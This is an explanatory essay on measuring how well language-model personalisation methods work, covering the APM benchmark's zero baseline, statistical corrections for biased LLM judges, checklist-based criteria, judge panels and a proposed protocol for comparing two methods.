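The judge's bias affects only J_j(y), which the proof multiplies by zero.

Suppose there is one trait, enthusiasm, and one principle, persuasiveness. A coin flip decides whether enthusiastic users want persuasive answers (heads, C = +1) or the opposite (tails, C = −1). A model that ignores the user writes an answer that the judge rates 8 for persuasiveness. Multiplied by C, this rating gives a score of +8 on heads and −8 on tails, which averages zero. If the judge overrates persuasiveness and gives the answer 10, the scores of +10 and −10 still average zero. A model that has learned how the coin landed can write the persuasive answer on heads and a plainer one, rated 4, on tails. It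 scores +8 and −4, an average of +2.

The proof also covers a model that reads the history and relies on stereotypes, for instance by giving enthusiastic users enthusiastic answers. Its answers still don't depend on C, so its expected score is also zero. A method can raise its expected score only by learning from the training users' scores.

An average score of zero doesn't guarantee a win rate of 50%. Suppose C is +3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, so that its average is zero. Models A and B both ignore the user, and the judge rates A's answers 8 for persuasiveness and B's 4. A outscores B only when C is positive, so its win rate is 25%.

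The win rate therefore also requires that, for any given user, each set of preferences be exactly as likely as its opposite. Each set under which A wins by some margin then has an equally likely opposite under which A loses by that margin. A fair coin meets this condition, because A beats B on heads (+8 against +4) and loses by the same margin on tails (−8 against −4). Even then, the win rate is exactly 50% only if a tie counts as half a win. If 10% of comparisons are ties and count as zero wins, it is 45%.

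Spohn and colleagues checked the idea on the four sets of unpersonalised answers that had received such different personalisation ratings. The judge rated these answers on the ten principles, and the researchers reversed each rating with a probability of one half, then averaged the ratings for each set. The four averages were between 5.40 and 5.52, near the scale's midpoint of 5.5.

### Routing and the weaker methods

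The table shows each method's win-loss ratio. This is the number of users for whom its answer outscored a generic one, divided by the number for whom it scored lower.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Examples from similar users | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Summaries of similar users' preferences | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| History turned into a learned prompt vector | 1.00 | – |
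| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Routing, given the true preference | 1.64 | 2.88 |

Routing trains a small classifier to predict one principle and a direction from the user's history, such as "persuasive" or "not persuasive". The language model then receives this as an instruction. A ratio of 1.79 means that routing won 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. When Spohn and colleagues supplied the true preference instead of the classifier's prediction, the figure was 74%, so much of the difficulty lies in working out what the user wants. The ratio rose with longer histories, from 1.52 with one past prompt to 2.21 with four.

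The methods that retrieve the three training users who seem most similar to the new user did little better than chance on Qwen and no better than chance on Llama. The language model has to infer what the new user would like from those users' examples or summaries. Adding more training users hardly helped these methods, while routing's ratio rose from 1.23 with 500 training users to 1.79 with 4,000.

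The APM score also leaves out side effects. With routing, Qwen's accuracy on a test of age stereotypes fell from 93% to 79%.

### What the zero baseline can't guarantee

The theorem determines the score of a model that has learned nothing about the preferences, but it doesn't ensure that the judge measures a successful method correctly. In the coin example, a judge that rated the plainer answer 7 instead of 4 would cut the successful model's average from +2 to +0.5. And since gpt-oss-120b supplies both the training scores and the final ones, a method can gain by learning what that particular model rates as "gentle". The formula also assumes that more of a preferred quality is always better, so it can't penalise an answer for being too gentle for a user who likes gentle answers.

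In real life, someone who writes tersely may well want terse answers, and a good assistant would guess this. APM doesn't reward such guesses because its users' tastes are random. A high score therefore shows only that a method can learn an unfamiliar link between traits and tastes in simulated users. Spohn and colleagues used simulated users because they considered real judgements too expensive at this scale.

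### Correcting a win rate

Suppose that people prefer method X to method Y on a share θ of prompts. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge picks X when people prefer X, and q₀ the probability that it picks Y when people prefer Y. Ignoring ties, the judge's win rate for X is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Take a judge that is right 72.5% of the time in both directions, which is about how well GPT-4o predicted users' choices on PRISM. If X's true win rate is 70%, the judge reports 0.725 × 0.70 + 0.275 × 0.30, or 59%. Solving for θ recovers the true figure:

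θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.59 − 0.275) / 0.45 = 0.70

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models and add a confidence interval. The interval allows for error in the judge's win rate and in the estimates of q₁ and q₀, which come from a smaller sample that people have labelled. For personalisation, the users themselves have to label this sample, because labels from strangers would correct the win rate towards the strangers' opinion.

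Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this formula with prediction-powered inference, which measures the judge's average error on the labelled pairs and subtracts it:

θ = judge's win rate on the unlabelled pairs − (judge's win rate − users' win rate on the labelled pairs)

A tuned version starts from the users' verdicts and gives the judge a weight λ, which is small when the judge is poor:

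θ = users' win rate on the labelled pairs + λ × (judge's win rate on the unlabelled pairs − judge's win rate on the labelled pairs)

Suppose that the 72.5% judge has compared X and Y on 400 prompts, and that users and the judge have both given verdicts on another 200. The approximate variance formulas give these 95% intervals when the true win rate is 70%:

| Method of estimation | Expected result | 95% interval |
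|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 59% | 54% to 64% |
| Inverted formula | 70% | 53% to 87% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | 61% to 79% |
| Tuned version | 70% | 64% to 76% |
| The 200 users' verdicts alone | 70% | 64% to 76% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it misses the true value. The inverted formula is right on average but very imprecise, because dividing by 0.45 more than doubles any error in the numerator. The tuned version is barely more precise than using the user labels alone. The judge's 400 verdicts add as much precision as about 27 extra user labels, and even unlimited verdicts would add only as much as about 43. A judge that was right 90% of the time would help much more. With unlimited verdicts from it, an estimate using 200 user labels would be as precise as one using about 500 labels alone.

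According to Lee and colleagues' formula, when two models are evenly matched, a judge has to be right more than about 85% of the time before the inverted formula beats averaging the same human labels. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the task was easier. When they applied the correction to the Chatbot Arena win rates of six models, the intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, as intended, but were 18 to 27 points wide.

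These were votes on general quality. Judges are usually less accurate when they predict an individual's taste from a persona, so a laboratory with 200 verdicts from real users should rely mostly on those verdicts.

### When the correction makes things worse

The inverted formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled sample as in the comparison. A laboratory might measure these rates once on older methods and reuse them to save money, but the correction fails if a new method's style makes the judge err more often.

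Suppose the judge was right 72.5% of the time on the older methods, whichever method users preferred. The new method, X, often mentions facts about the user, and the judge overrates such answers. It picks X on 85% of the prompts where users prefer X, but picks Y on only 60% of those where they prefer Y. Its average accuracy is still 72.5%. If users prefer each method on half the prompts, the measured win rate for X is 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5, or 62.5%. Applying the formula with the old error rates gives (0.625 − 0.275) / 0.45, or 78%. The correction has increased the error from 12.5 points to 28.

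*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows, with real data, that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can widen a false gap between them. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower when judged by Mistral Large and 11.5 points lower when judged by Gemma 4 31B. The shared correction widened these deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's.

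Fiedler recommends reporting q₁ + q₀ − 1 for each model, along with the difference between the models. A large difference is a reason not to use shared error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing them is safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the differences were statistically compatible with zero, yet the correction with shared error rates still gave Qwen a clear lead.

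Drawing the labelled pairs at random from the comparison itself avoids the problem. Prediction-powered inference then stays unbiased even if the judge favours one method, because the labelled pairs reflect the same favouritism. But it isn't suited to reusing labelled pairs. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the true win rate differs between the labelled pairs and the test, whereas the inverted formula stays unbiased as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

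### Narrow criteria

In APM, the judge rates an answer on one style at a time and the formula combines the ratings, so the judge never has to decide whether the answer suits the user. General quality is less likely to affect these ratings, because neither end of a scale such as casual to formal is better in itself. This approach also allows judges to be checked without human labels. Spohn and colleagues asked candidate judges to rate how well an answer followed a principle and, separately, how well it avoided that principle. On a scale from 1 to 10, the two ratings should add up to about 11, so a judge that gives high marks for both is unreliable.

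*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) adds weights for how much each criterion matters to the user. Suppose a patient gives empathy a weight of 0.7 and the right level of jargon 0.3. An answer with 5 points for empathy and 2 for jargon scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1, and a second answer with 3 points for empathy and 5 for jargon scores 3.6. For a medical student with the opposite weights, the scores are 2.9 and 4.4, so the second answer wins. The aggregated win rate in *Personalized Soups* can't represent this difference.

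PrefDisco also reports results on a scale where 0 is the model's generic answer and 100 is its answer when it knows all the user's preferences. Unlike a win rate, this indicates how much of the possible benefit a method achieved. Models that first questioned a simulated user scored below zero in 61 of 210 combinations of model and task. (The scale becomes unstable if knowing the preferences hardly helps, since it divides by that benefit.)

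In PrefDisco, language models choose the criteria by selecting which attributes matter to a given user and problem. Three people who made the same kind of choice for 20 cases agreed only moderately (κ = 0.46). Errors in this choice affect every later score, however well the judge applies the criteria.

In *PREF*, Fu, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) have a model write a general checklist for each question, adapt it to the user, and score answers against the adapted version. They tested this on 200 questions with four possible answers each. In one, a user who dislikes fish asks for a Japanese dish. Llama 3 8B found the suitable answer 92% of the time with the adapted checklist, compared with 84% when the prompt only reminded it of the preference. With GPT-4.1 mini, about a quarter of the criteria added for individual users named something to avoid, while none of the general ones did. Checklists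 therefore seem good at catching violations of a stated dislike, but the test is weaker evidence of how well they handle matters of taste, where no answer is plainly wrong.

The survey *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025) describes ExPerT, which splits an answer and a reference text into single facts and compares their content and writing style, with no need for a checklist. This could work for a tool that drafts someone's emails, because the person's real emails can serve as references. But someone who asks a chatbot a question has usually not written an ideal answer to compare against.

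Narrow criteria therefore work best when users supply them. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* suggests that even users' own lists may be incomplete, so it is worth also asking the same users for an overall choice.

### Several judges

A majority vote of three judges, each right 72.5% of the time, is right 81% of the time if they make their mistakes independently. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

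Real panels are somewhere in between. Suppose that on 20% of pairs, all the judges are misled by the same feature, such as a pointless mention of the user's job, and that their other mistakes are independent. Three judges with the same individual accuracy then reach 78%, and adding more judges can't raise that above 80%. Fiedler's two judges came from different companies but produced the same false ranking, so using several model families doesn't ensure independence.

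A panel of judges is still useful because it can reveal when a lead appears with one judge and disappears with another, as OPAD's lead over self-contrastive decoding did on HH-RLHF. Readers need to know when this happens, and publishing each judge's win rate separately gives them more information than a majority vote. Agreement among judges is weaker evidence than disagreement, and Fu and colleagues suggest human spot checks as another safeguard.

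### A protocol for comparing two methods

Suppose a laboratory wants to compare two personalisation methods, X and Y, on the same base model. It could proceed as follows:

1. Recruit 50 users. Each writes a short principle and then supplies eight questions of their own, which gives 400 prompts.
2. Answer every question with X, with Y, and with the base model given the principle in its prompt. This prompted baseline shows whether either method adds anything to a plain instruction.
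3. Answer every question again with X and Y, but give them another user's principle. Use each principle once, and avoid swapping users who want much the same thing.
4. Choose a judge with downloadable weights from a different model family than the base model. Keep a copy, and publish its exact version, prompt and settings.
5. Give the judge the real user's principle and show it every pair in both orders. Count a win only if it picks the same answer both times, and otherwise a tie. Publish wins, ties and losses, and decide in advance that a tie is half a win.
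6. Have each user compare X and Y on four of their own questions, chosen at random, without knowing which method wrote which answer. This gives 200 first-person judgements.
7. Check separately whether the answers are correct.

Step 3 is the shuffled-user control, which is needed because general quality can be mistaken for personal fit, as happened on Ma and colleagues' benchmark. If X ignores the principle, its answers for the right user and the wrong one come from the same distribution, so the expected win rate is 50% whatever the judge's bias. Each principle also appears once on each side of the comparison, so the judge's bias toward one style should largely cancel out.

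The judge's results might look like this:

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 180 | 100 | 120 | 57.5% |
| X against the prompted baseline | 184 | 112 | 104 | 60% |
| Y against the prompted baseline | 150 | 116 | 134 | 52% |
| X with the right principle against X with a wrong one | 260 | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Y with the right principle against Y with a wrong one | 248 | 80 | 72 | 72% |

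The principle clearly affects the output of both methods, but Y hardly improves on a plain prompt. If X had won only 51% against itself with a wrong principle, its 60% win rate against the baseline would have come from something other than personalisation. The 95% interval for X's win rate against Y is about 53% to 62%, so X is clearly ahead under this judge.

Now suppose the users prefer X on 104 of their 200 pairs and Y on 84, with 12 ties, which is a win rate of 55%. The judge's win rate for X is 59% on those pairs and 56% on the other 200. With a weight of 0.2 for the judge, the tuned formula gives 55 + 0.2 × (56 − 59), or 54.4%, with an interval of roughly 48% to 61%. The laboratory can report that X follows written principles better according to this judge, but not that users prefer it. The interval should probably be wider, because each user's four verdicts aren't independent. Resampling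 whole users instead of single verdicts would account for this.

If users really prefer X 55% of the time, about 360 independent verdicts would bring the lower end of the interval up to 50%. At three minutes each, the verdicts would take users 18 hours and cost $630 at the $35 an hour that Balepur and colleagues paid participants in the early trial of their research tool.
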